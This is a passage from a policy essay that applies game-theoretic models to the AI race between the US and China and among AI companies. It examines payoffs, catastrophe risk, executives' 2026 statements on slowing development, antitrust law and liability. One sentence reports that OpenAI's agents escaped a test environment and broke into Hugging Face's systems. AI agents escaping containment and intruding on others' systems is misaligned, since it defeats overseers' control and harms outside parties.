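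If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. The payoffs are therefore

R = (A + B)/2

T = (1 − x)A + xB − c

P = (A + B)/2 − c

S = xA + (1 − x)B − c.

Temptation, T − R, is (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c. Fear, P − S, is (0.5 − x)(A − B). Accelerating is therefore dominant if (0.5 − x)(A − B) exceeds c. If it is less than c, there are two equilibria, one in which both accelerate and one in which neither does.

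Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25. Then (0.5 − x)(A − B) is 2, and the game changes when c passes 2.

| Cost of danger (c) | T | R | P | S | Game | Required confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 3 | Prisoner's dilemma | None is enough |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 1 | Stag hunt | 67% |
| 6 | 2 | 6 | 0 | −2 | Stag hunt | 33% |
| 20 | −12 | 6 | −14 | −16 | Stag hunt | 10% |

Abraham and colleagues describe this as weighing the benefits of being first against the risks, but the danger can deter a country from accelerating without outweighing the whole benefit. In this example, being first is worth 8 more than being second, but accelerating raises a country's chance of being first only from 50 to 75 per cent, so a loss of 2 from the danger is enough to remove the temptation.

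In the stag hunt, the required confidence is 2/c, which falls as the danger grows but never reaches zero. As in Grace's games, a second racer adds nothing to the danger but improves its own chance of being first, so a country whose rival is accelerating does better by accelerating too, however large c is. The model therefore has no harmony game unless the slower country is more likely to win.

As Abraham and colleagues acknowledge, the game would change if two racers were more dangerous than one. Suppose the second racer lowers both countries' payoffs by another 3. With c at 3, P falls to 0 while S stays at 1, so each country does better to develop at the normal pace whatever the other does. With c at 1, T is 7, R is 6, S is 3 and P is 2, so the game becomes chicken, in which each country would like to be the only one accelerating.

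### When the countries can choose again

In a second version, AGI may or may not arrive in each round. If it doesn't, the countries earn something from the AI they have so far. Suppose AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, so that on average nine rounds pass without it.

If each country must choose one pace and keep to it, small differences in earnings can determine which game they are playing. With c at 1, the temptation to accelerate alone is 1. Restraint becomes stable if two careful countries each earn more than a ninth of a unit per round above what a lone accelerator would earn. But higher earnings from accelerating can turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, and with c at 3, an advantage of just over a ninth per round is enough. Abraham and colleagues say that cooperation is easier when AGI is less likely to arrive in any one round, but that is true only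 if careful development is more profitable in the meantime.

If countries can change pace, each can threaten to accelerate permanently once the other does. Suppose earnings are the same at either pace and c is 1. A country that accelerates first gains 0.2 on average, which is the advantage of 2 multiplied by the 10 per cent chance that AGI arrives before the other responds. But it loses 1, because both countries then accelerate until AGI arrives. Restraint is therefore stable, even though a single round is a prisoner's dilemma. A country would benefit from cheating only if it stayed hidden for at least seven rounds.

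The threat weakens as AGI gets closer. Once the chance of AGI arriving in the next round exceeds 50 per cent, accelerating is worthwhile despite the threat. If both countries can foresee this, the problem of a known last round returns, and they may accelerate from the start. This doesn't happen when c is 3, because neither country would want to accelerate alone even in the last round. Abraham and colleagues keep the chance of AGI the same in every round, but note that it might rise.

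*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models how long a pause between the United States and China could last when each has to pay to monitor the other. Cooperation can be sustained for nearly 32 months if monitoring costs half as much as in the main case, but not at all if it costs twice as much. Mutual racing is also an equilibrium, so low monitoring costs make a pause possible but don't guarantee it.

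### A catastrophe that cancels out

Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that a worse catastrophe does not slow the race. Suppose safe AGI is worth 10 to the country that deploys it first and nothing to the other. Deploying it subtracts 1 from that country's payoff, and there is a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which each country loses 50. The first country's expected payoff is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 − 1 = −3, and the other's is −0.2 × 50 = −10.

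Leading is better by 7. If the loss from the catastrophe were 500 instead, the leader's expected payoff would be −93 and the follower's −100, and the difference would still be 7. Both countries suffer the catastrophe, so its size doesn't affect whether leading is better than following. In Tan's model, the "suicide region" that the Lowy Institute described is the set of conditions in which countries rush to deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. This region grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

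But that comparison assumes somebody will deploy. If neither country does, each gets 0, the benchmark Tan uses to decide whether deployment makes a loss. A country that was sure its rival would wait would therefore wait too, because 0 is better than the −3 it would get by deploying alone. In the suicide region, then, a country's only reason to deploy is fear of being second.

To see how much trust the countries need, suppose each has an even chance of being the leader if both try to deploy. P is then −6.5, and the game is a stag hunt with a required confidence of 54 per cent. If the catastrophe causes a loss of 500, the required confidence is below 4 per cent. So a worse catastrophe enlarges the suicide region, as Tan shows, but it also makes that region easier to stay out of if countries have any real hope of mutual restraint.

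Tan says the model by Abraham and colleagues describes the choice before a race begins, when a rival might still cooperate. In Tan's model, the race is already under way and each country expects the other to accelerate. The size of the catastrophe matters only if that expectation is wrong or could be made wrong.

Countries may also think they are more careful than their rivals. If each thinks its own AGI is 80 per cent likely to be safe and the other's only 70 per cent, the expected loss from following rises from 10 to 15, and the required confidence rises from 54 to 67 per cent. Both countries then have a stronger reason to rush, although at least one of them must be mistaken.

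One of Tan's remedies is to share the value of safe AGI. In the first example, promising the follower about 44 per cent of that value would make leading and following equally good. A country would then have no reason to rush even if it expected its rival to deploy.

### A leader and a laggard

Roussel and colleagues model two states, one of which may be ahead of the other. Each either races or "pauses", which here means developing superintelligence with full safety, so one of them builds it even if both pause. If the winner raced, it has a 15 per cent chance of losing control.

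A safe win is worth 1. A safe loss is worth 1 minus the winner's advantage, so it is worth nothing if that advantage is 1. Each state loses C if control is lost. Roussel and colleagues allow C to be much larger than 1, which makes losing control worse than defeat.

How much racing helps depends on a quantity called technological uncertainty. When it is 0.1, a state that races alone against an equal raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent. If the winner's advantage is 1, two states that both pause can each expect a payoff of 0.5. A lone racer can expect 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), which is less than 0.5 when C is above about 1.6, so mutual pausing is then stable.

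Pausing can also be worthwhile when the other state races. The state that pauses still has an 18 per cent chance of winning, and if it wins there is no loss of control, so the total risk of losing control falls from 15 to 12 per cent. When C is above about 8.9, this reduction is worth more than the better chance of winning from racing, and each state should pause whatever the other does.

The thresholds move a good deal when the assumptions change. The table is for two equal states.

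| Winner's advantage | Technological uncertainty | Risk if the winner raced | Mutual pause is stable if C exceeds | Pausing is always best if C exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 15% | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 15% | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 5% | 2.9 | 5.2 |

Below the lower threshold, both states race, which Roussel and colleagues call preemption. Between the two thresholds, the game is a stag hunt, which they call trust, and above the higher threshold it is safe harmony. A stable pause may still need a lot of trust. Under the assumptions in the top row, a state needs to be 79 per cent confident that the other will hold back if C is 2, and 20 per cent confident if C is 5.

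Roussel and colleagues describe technological uncertainty as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. But in their formulas one state always wins, and greater uncertainty only makes the winner harder to predict. The second row therefore shows that states have less reason to race when cutting corners does less to help them win, but not what they would do if they doubted that anyone could build superintelligence.

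Suppose one state is far enough ahead to win 90 per cent of the time if both pause. The winner's advantage is 1, uncertainty is 0.1 and C is 2. The leader prefers to keep a mutual pause. But the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 10 to 33 per cent by racing alone. This increases its expected payoff from 0.10 to 0.18, after allowing for the risk of catastrophe.

The leader still does better to pause, with an expected payoff of 0.57, compared with 0.47 if it races too. The result is the fourth outcome, subversion, in which the leader pauses, the laggard races and there is a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe. More trust wouldn't help, since the laggard would race even if it were certain that the leader would pause.

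With a smaller lead, the laggard's incentive to race can lead both states to race. Suppose the leader would win 80 per cent of the time and C is still 2. The leader would pause if the laggard paused, but it does better to race if the laggard races. The laggard races in either case, so both race.

The leader might be able to persuade the laggard to pause by promising it something if it loses. In the example with the 90 per cent lead, the laggard would prefer to pause if a safe loss were worth at least 0.36 to it instead of nothing. In this model the winner gets 1 whatever the loser receives, so keeping the promise takes nothing from the leader. A real government would have to decide what it was willing to give up, and the laggard would have to believe that the leader would keep its promise after winning.

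### Sabotage, and races that cause themselves

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation produces the fastest economic growth, but in equilibrium each country sabotages the other. Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, each of which makes competition worse. Cooperation on nonproliferation becomes possible only when the model also includes existential and systemic risks that build up over time.

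Repetition makes things worse in Root's model but can support restraint in Abraham and colleagues' model. Either result is possible in a race between states. A new weapon or a successful first strike could leave the victim unable to retaliate, as when one faction in a civil war seizes the state.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggested in 2025 that states could deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that tried. If that worked, it would lower a state's payoff from racing alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that the threat might delay a race, but that better chips and algorithms would eventually allow projects without giant data centres. If cyberattacks stopped working, states would also have to threaten missile strikes, which would risk nuclear war.

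They mainly object that the racing argument treats the rival's choice as fixed. A country that races may convince its rival that restraint is hopeless, and so cause the race it feared. With their revised payoffs (T and R are both 3, P is 1 and S is 0), racing is never worse for a country that cannot influence its rival. But if the rival is 60 per cent likely to hold back when the country does, and 10 per cent likely when it races, holding back is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and racing is worth 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2.

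The rival can respond like this only if it can see or reasonably infer what the country is doing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a country should race if its rival is certain to race regardless, because they think this is unrealistic.

### What the disagreement rests on

The dilemma stops being real at the same point in the models by Abraham and colleagues and Roussel and colleagues. The second model includes a case of two equal states in which a lone racer wins 82 per cent of the time and a loser gets nothing. In the first model's terms, A is 1, B is 0 and x is 0.18, so the temptation disappears when the danger lowers a lone racer's payoff by more than 0.32. In the second model, it disappears when C is 1.6. The lone racer then has a 12 per cent chance of ending up with −1.6 instead of 1, an expected loss of 0.32.

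The two models differ on what happens when the other side is racing. In Abraham and colleagues' model, holding back does nothing to reduce the danger, so racing is always the best reply to racing. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a careful state might win and prevent the catastrophe. That possibility lowers the risk by only three percentage points in their main case, but it makes harmony possible. Because both models assume that states are rational and selfish, whether they are is a less important question than whether one careful project can make a reckless race safer.

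The temptation to race also depends on what happens if nobody does. In both of these models somebody still builds advanced AI, so a state that agrees to restraint with an equal rival expects to lose half the time. Under a ban on building superintelligence, each state would instead keep the present world. Suppose a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 0, and a state that broke the ban alone would be sure to win, with a 15 per cent chance of losing control. A government that valued the present world at 0.9 would not be tempted to break the ban at any C, while one that valued it at 0.3 would be tempted unless C was above about 3.7. Two governments that agree about the danger could therefore disagree about a ban because one is happier with its present position.

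No one has measured these payoffs, and some of the most important ones are opinions held by a few leaders. The models assume that both sides see the danger alike, which Abraham and colleagues and Roussel and colleagues both list as a limitation. Under the assumptions in the top row of the table, two equal states end up in preemption if one government thinks C is 1 and the other thinks it is 5. Similarly, in Papenhausen's model, two governments both built when only one of them thought the danger was high.

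## Whether AI companies and governments share an interest in slowing down

Whether the AI race is a real dilemma depends largely on what a few executives and officials want and believe. In 2026, many of them said publicly that AI development should slow down, or explained why it could not.

### What they have said

At Davos in January, someone asked Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause in AI development if every company and country joined in. "I think so," he replied. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said he would also prefer a slower pace, but that it was very hard to get an enforceable agreement in which both sides slowed down.

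In June Anthropic called for a way to coordinate a pause. According to Quartz (2026), it did not propose pausing alone, because that would change who led the field without starting the wider deliberation it wanted. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition that mentioned "intense competitive pressure" against slowing alone. According to Fortune (2026), they wanted the US government to support international work on the tools that would make a slowdown possible, but were not yet asking any company to slow down. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told reporters that month that pacing AI was "in everyone's interest".

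Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* describes the executives at Davos as facing a prisoner's dilemma, because each would prefer to slow down but none would do so unilaterally. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) used the same label in July, because any lab or country that slowed alone would risk defeat. But players in a stag hunt also prefer mutual cooperation and refuse to go first, so neither reason shows that the situation is a prisoner's dilemma rather than a stag hunt.

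On 12 September, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies take longer to make their models safe and let outside evaluators check that they had. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, all endorsed the idea within nine hours. But Amodei set a limit, writing that Chinese projects would pull ahead if American companies slowed by more than their lead over China.

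Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, had gone further four days earlier, saying of a pause, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). At the end of November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called for legal limits on the pace of development but described stopping altogether as "both infeasible and undesirable".

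| Date in 2026 | Speaker | Position | Ranking it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Hassabis | Would back a pause that everyone joined | R above P |
| June | Anthropic | Pausing alone would change who leads | P above S |
| July | Altman | Pacing is in everyone's interest | R above P |
| 8 September | Bessent | America can't pause because China won't | P above S |
| 12 September | Amodei | Slow down together, but by no more than the lead over China | R above P for companies, P above S for states |
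| 30 November | Amodei | Stopping is undesirable | Possibly P above R, for a complete stop |

None of these statements compares T, the payoff from continuing while rivals stop, with R, the payoff when everyone stops. To make that comparison, an executive would have to say what his company would do if he were certain that every rival had stopped.

In his November essay, Amodei gives three reasons against stopping AI development: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build AI safely. The first reason would no longer apply if everyone else had stopped, but the other two would. A developer who believed those two would have reason to continue alone, so a complete stop might not last even if everyone agreed to it.

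He may rank the outcomes differently if the choice is between a fast pace and a slower one. He thinks an extra year or two of work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend) could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic could therefore be in a stag hunt over a delay and in a prisoner's dilemma, or even a deadlock, over a ban. When an executive says he favours "slowing down", we can't tell which game he thinks he is in without knowing how much he wants to slow down.

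### Words and costly acts

A developer that intended to race would still want its rivals to slow down, so it too would call for a general slowdown. Aumann raised the same objection to promises between stag hunters. Developers' statements also have audiences other than their rivals. The September statements came 51 days before the midterm elections, while members of Congress were demanding action on AI. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on others' terms.

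David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that technology companies often say one thing and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals in several states for compulsory outside audits.

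*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that when Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing the race, the company was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leader has an obvious interest in a pace that keeps everyone in the same order, and Amodei wrote that coordination would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". In the model by Roussel and colleagues, too, a leader may want a mutual pause that a laggard would break. This explanation fits Altman and Musk less well if their companies were behind, but agreeing on social media required little of them.

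Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September because he thought neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. His colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, publicly supported him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. Their behaviour is fairly good evidence that people inside the companies believe in the danger, but weaker evidence about the companies' payoffs, because neither man decides how fast Anthropic goes.

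Anthropic has also slowed down somewhat on its own. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and it delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. This difference is what one would expect if Anthropic is willing to slow down a little alone and more if its rivals must do the same.

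But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also want such a law, since the law would bind its rivals. Amodei's proposal is therefore evidence against a deadlock over the pace of development, but it is not much evidence about whether a company would be tempted to keep racing if its rivals slowed down.

It is also unclear how much the delay cost Anthropic, whose shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement. Investors may have been reacting to something else, or they may have thought a reputation for caution was worth a six-week delay. A delay that raises a company's value is not the costly first move that Kydd's model requires, because a company that meant to race could copy it without losing value.

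OpenAI also paused part of its model development in the summer, after its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was responding to its own failure, so the pause is weak evidence of what it would do to reduce a danger that everybody shares. Anthropic's delay gives its rivals a chance to provide better evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that OpenAI wants to pace too. If OpenAI now delayed a model, knowing that Anthropic could not recover the six weeks, that would count against the idea that it only wants others to slow down.

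### When a company's interest differs from the public's

A company that launches a model early keeps much of the profit, while other people bear much of any harm. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Suppose two companies each decide whether to launch a model early or test it for longer. If only one launches early, it takes $10 billion of business from the other. Each early launch also has a 10 per cent chance of causing $300 billion of damage, an expected loss of $30 billion.

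If the law and angry customers make a company pay for a tenth of the damage it does, its payoffs in billions are as follows.

| | The other waits | The other launches early |
|---|---|---|
| You wait | 0 | −10 |
| You launch early | 10 − 3 = 7 | −3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it would remain one even if both companies agreed on every fact about the danger. Each early launch costs the public an expected $27 billion, and neither company has a selfish reason to take that loss into account.

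If each company had to pay for half of the damage, its expected cost would be $15 billion. Launching early alone would then be worth −5, and launching against an early rival would be worth −15 instead of −10. Both companies would wait whatever the other did. In this example the dilemma disappears when a company bears more than a third of the damage, and no trust is needed, because each launch adds a danger of its own. (In the models where only the first superintelligence matters, a second racer adds nothing, and fear remains.)

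Liability can't work like this for human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. But executives and shareholders would die too, so if they believe extinction could happen, their interests are closer to the public's in preventing it than in preventing a disaster that would only be very expensive.

*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) makes the public a separate player. It ranks the outcomes for two developers and for humanity from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). Each cell lists the developers' rankings, then humanity's.

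| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3, 4 | 1, 4, 2 |
| A defects | 4, 1, 2 | 2, 2, 1 |

In the essay's dilemma, humanity does best when both developers hold back, but each developer would do better by defecting. The essay contends that this dilemma is permanent. Overuse makes a fishery less worth exploiting, whereas an AI developer's lead may grow, and its rivals may not get a second round to punish it. These points explain why a temptation to defect might last, but they don't show that it exists. The rank of 4 for defecting alone assumes that the winner keeps control of its AI. The essay concedes that if racing makes loss of control likely, the game begins to turn into a stag hunt, though only once the developers believe this.

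Companies can also share an interest that the public does not. Suppose two AI companies each spend $10 billion a year competing for the same customers. If both halved their spending, each would save $5 billion and keep its customers, who would pay the same for models that improved more slowly. Both companies would gain from this agreement even if AI posed no danger. So when rivals say they would all like to slow down, the slowdown might protect humanity or just save the companies money.

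### Disagreement about the danger and the cost of delay

Amodei and Musk have both put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more. Altman has said only that it is not zero, and Hassabis that it is probably not negligible. In Papenhausen's model, if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when the chance of catastrophe reaches 10 per cent. Amodei and Musk could therefore see a stag hunt where Altman and Hassabis see a prisoner's dilemma.

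It may also be wrong to use a single risk figure for the whole industry, because a developer's temptation to build depends on the risk it sees in its *own* project if nobody else is racing. Amodei objects to the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, because he thinks the risk depends on how carefully people build it. A developer could think that the race has a 20 per cent chance of ending in disaster, but that its own careful project would have only a 3 per cent chance without competition. It would sincerely want the race to end, but would still be tempted to build after everyone else had stopped.

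A voluntary agreement is harder to keep with more competitors. If a company faces three rivals and thinks each is independently 90 per cent likely to keep to a slower pace, it should expect a 73 per cent chance that all three will. With ten rivals, the chance is 35 per cent. One small company breaking a pact may not matter much. But Axios reported in July that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were catching up with the best American ones, so the number of developers whose cooperation matters may be growing.

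People also disagree about whether slowing down would be a gain at all. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Bostrom, whose argument about life extension was discussed earlier, weighs the lives lost to delay against the risk of catastrophe.

About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent a sixth of those deaths, delaying it by a year would result in about 10 million more deaths. With eight billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than one in 800. If superintelligence would prevent nearly all deaths, that threshold would be about one in 130. Someone who counted the extra years that people might live, as Bostrom does, would require a larger reduction in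 risk, and someone who counted future generations would accept a much smaller one.

People who think a year of safety research would achieve almost nothing should therefore oppose even a slowdown that everyone else joined. Amodei expected almost nothing from such research in 2023 because he thought researchers could learn little about dangerous AI from the weak models of the time. He now calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" of such information. As he came to expect more from a delay, he also changed his view of whether a joint slowdown (R) was better than no slowdown (P).

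### Washington and Beijing

A government should take more of the harm from AI into account than a company does, because it answers to the people who would suffer it. It can also end a dilemma among companies by requiring all of them to slow down. But governments have other reasons to want AI to advance quickly. According to Axios, about 40 per cent of the American stock market and a third of the country's wealth depend on how well AI does, so a president who slowed the industry might cost many voters money before they saw any gain in safety.

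Bessent also said that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters". That is about how bad losing would be, which increases fear but not temptation. His claim that China won't pause is a prediction about the other player. We can't tell from either remark whether the United States would hold back if China did.

Other signs suggest that the Trump administration might not want to slow down. President Trump rejected the companies' calls for regulation, describing efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy", and his administration has repeatedly said that it wants American labs to outpace Chinese ones. If it would rather win than have both countries stop, better information about Chinese intentions would not change its mind.

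There is even less evidence about China. In a speech, President Xi Jinping mentioned the risk of losing control of AI. A centre at Fudan University has described Anthropic's June proposal as a way to gain time for work on alignment, though academics do not speak for the government. Berkowitz wrote in September that nobody in China was having a change of heart like that of the American executives.

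It would be premature to call this a perceptual dilemma, in which two governments both want restraint but each wrongly expects the other to race. Bessent's remark is consistent with that expectation, but there is little evidence that either government wants restraint.

The two governments have agreed on a smaller measure, a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed the White House's steps to set it up in his November essay. If rivals can tell each other what they think they saw, they are less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. That would be useful in a stag hunt, and probably in a prisoner's dilemma too, so the hotline isn't evidence of which one the governments are in.

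Amodei wants an extra year or two for alignment work, but thinks that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of China. If their lead is eight months, they can't take a year. Even if a law solved the collective action problem among American companies, the same problem would then arise between countries a few months later.

### Antitrust law

Companies that would all gain from slowing down may not be free to agree to do so, because American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to produce less. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may discourage AI companies from testing models together or sharing safety information, even where this would clearly do good. A joint pause is a harder legal case than joint testing, and *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead,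 2026) warns that the law might prevent one.

In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but didn't think it had to wait for legislation or an exemption before starting work.

Six days after the essay appeared, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They claim that the executives' public replies to Amodei helped form an illegal agreement to slow down, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They object to rivals replacing "individual accountability" with collective restraint, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for regulation.

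The subscribers' argument is reasonable if the companies' shared interest is in spending less. But if it is in avoiding a catastrophe, a ban on discussing it is especially harmful in a stag hunt, where the parties most need assurance that the others will cooperate. The lawsuit could also make executives more careful about saying publicly what they would do if others slowed down, and such statements are already hard to interpret.

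A legal penalty for agreeing to slow down can also change the game. Suppose the companies are in a stag hunt with R, T, P and S at 4, 3, 2 and 0, so each needs to be two-thirds confident that the other will slow down. If the agreement exposes each company to an expected legal cost of 0.5, R falls to 3.5 and the required confidence rises to 80 per cent. If the cost is more than 1, R falls below T, and the law has turned the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

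This does not mean that Congress should grant an antitrust exemption. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would give one to such powerful companies, because they could use it to collude. Regulators could instead publish guidance on which conversations between companies are legally safe, without letting the companies set the industry's pace among themselves. A law that set the pace would go further, since companies could obey it without agreeing on anything with each other.

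The government has already brought six AI companies together once, to sign a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "police yourselves" while pressing ahead and projecting optimism. Audits could help the companies trust one another later, but an accord on those terms gives none of them a reason to expect the others to slow down now.

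### Keeping a dangerous discovery secret

Rival companies might find it easier to coordinate on a dangerous discovery than on the pace of development. For example, two companies that separately found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet could jointly announce that they would keep their methods secret.

Such an announcement would require little sacrifice from either company, even though it would look like a triumph of cooperation. A company that published a way to break widely used cryptography would endanger its own systems and customers, enrage the government and gain little except attention. It would probably do best to keep quiet whatever its rival did, which makes secrecy close to a harmony game.

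Slowing down differs from keeping a discovery secret, because a company that slows down may lose customers to one that doesn't. A joint promise of secrecy would therefore be weak evidence that either company would slow down if it expected the other to do so too. It would be stronger evidence if both stopped the research behind the discovery while each could still profit from continuing it.

### Shared benefits and talk of a race

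Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, argue that global competition in AI looks more like a stag hunt than a race. Most arguments that AI is a stag hunt are based on a shared danger, but theirs is based on shared benefits. They argue that players in a race compete for something only one of them can have, whereas one country's use of an AI model doesn't stop another from using it. They also argue that the United States and China could both gain from trade and from working together on problems such as AI manipulation and lost jobs.

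Babic and Wong define a stag hunt partly by the kind of good at stake, which many can use at once but an owner can keep others from using. That definition doesn't determine the order of the payoffs. Suppose a country loses 1 by sharing its AI models and gains 3 from access to the other country's models. If both share, each gets 2. A country that uses the other's models without sharing its own gets 3, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. One of their examples looks rather like this. OpenAI shut out Chinese users, while anyone, including Americans, could keep using the open models of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

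Their argument works better for benefits that neither country can get unless both take part. They mention preventing the mistakes that arise when each side overestimates the threat from the other. Suppose a joint system to prevent them costs each country 1 to run and is worth 3 to each, but is useless unless both run it. Then each country gets 2 if both run it (R), −1 if it runs the system alone (S), and 0 if it doesn't run it (T and P). This is a stag hunt, and a country gains on average by taking part if it thinks the chance that the other will is more than one in three.

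Shared benefits and shared danger can also call for opposite policies. Babic and Wong consider selling computer chips to China a form of cooperation, and they accuse Amodei of encouraging talk of an arms race by supporting export controls. Amodei wants the controls because they protect the lead that gives American companies time to slow down. More trade could build trust between the two governments, but it could also shorten that lead. Neither side has measured which effect is larger.

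In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that describing AI development as a race is dangerous even if nobody is seriously racing, because the description can help start one and encourage developers to neglect safety. In *The Race to What?* (2026), Bauschard complains that people who warn of a Chinese lead rarely say which capabilities they mean, how large the lead would be or how it would turn into military domination.

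The stag hunt shows how claiming that a rival will never pause could do harm. Suppose two governments each need to be 60 per cent confident of the other's restraint before they will pause, and each is 65 per cent confident. If an official on one side announces that the other will never pause, and this lowers each government's confidence by ten points, both will race and the official will appear to have been right. Similarly, American students cooperated half as often when a prisoner's dilemma was called the "Wall Street Game".

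Speeches can encourage a race only where the parties would have cooperated if they had trusted each other. Governments that want to win whatever their rivals do will race anyway, and calling their contest a stag hunt won't stop them. An official who says that China will not pause may have good evidence, though Bessent did not say what his was. If the official is guessing, he risks damaging the trust that stag hunters need to cooperate.
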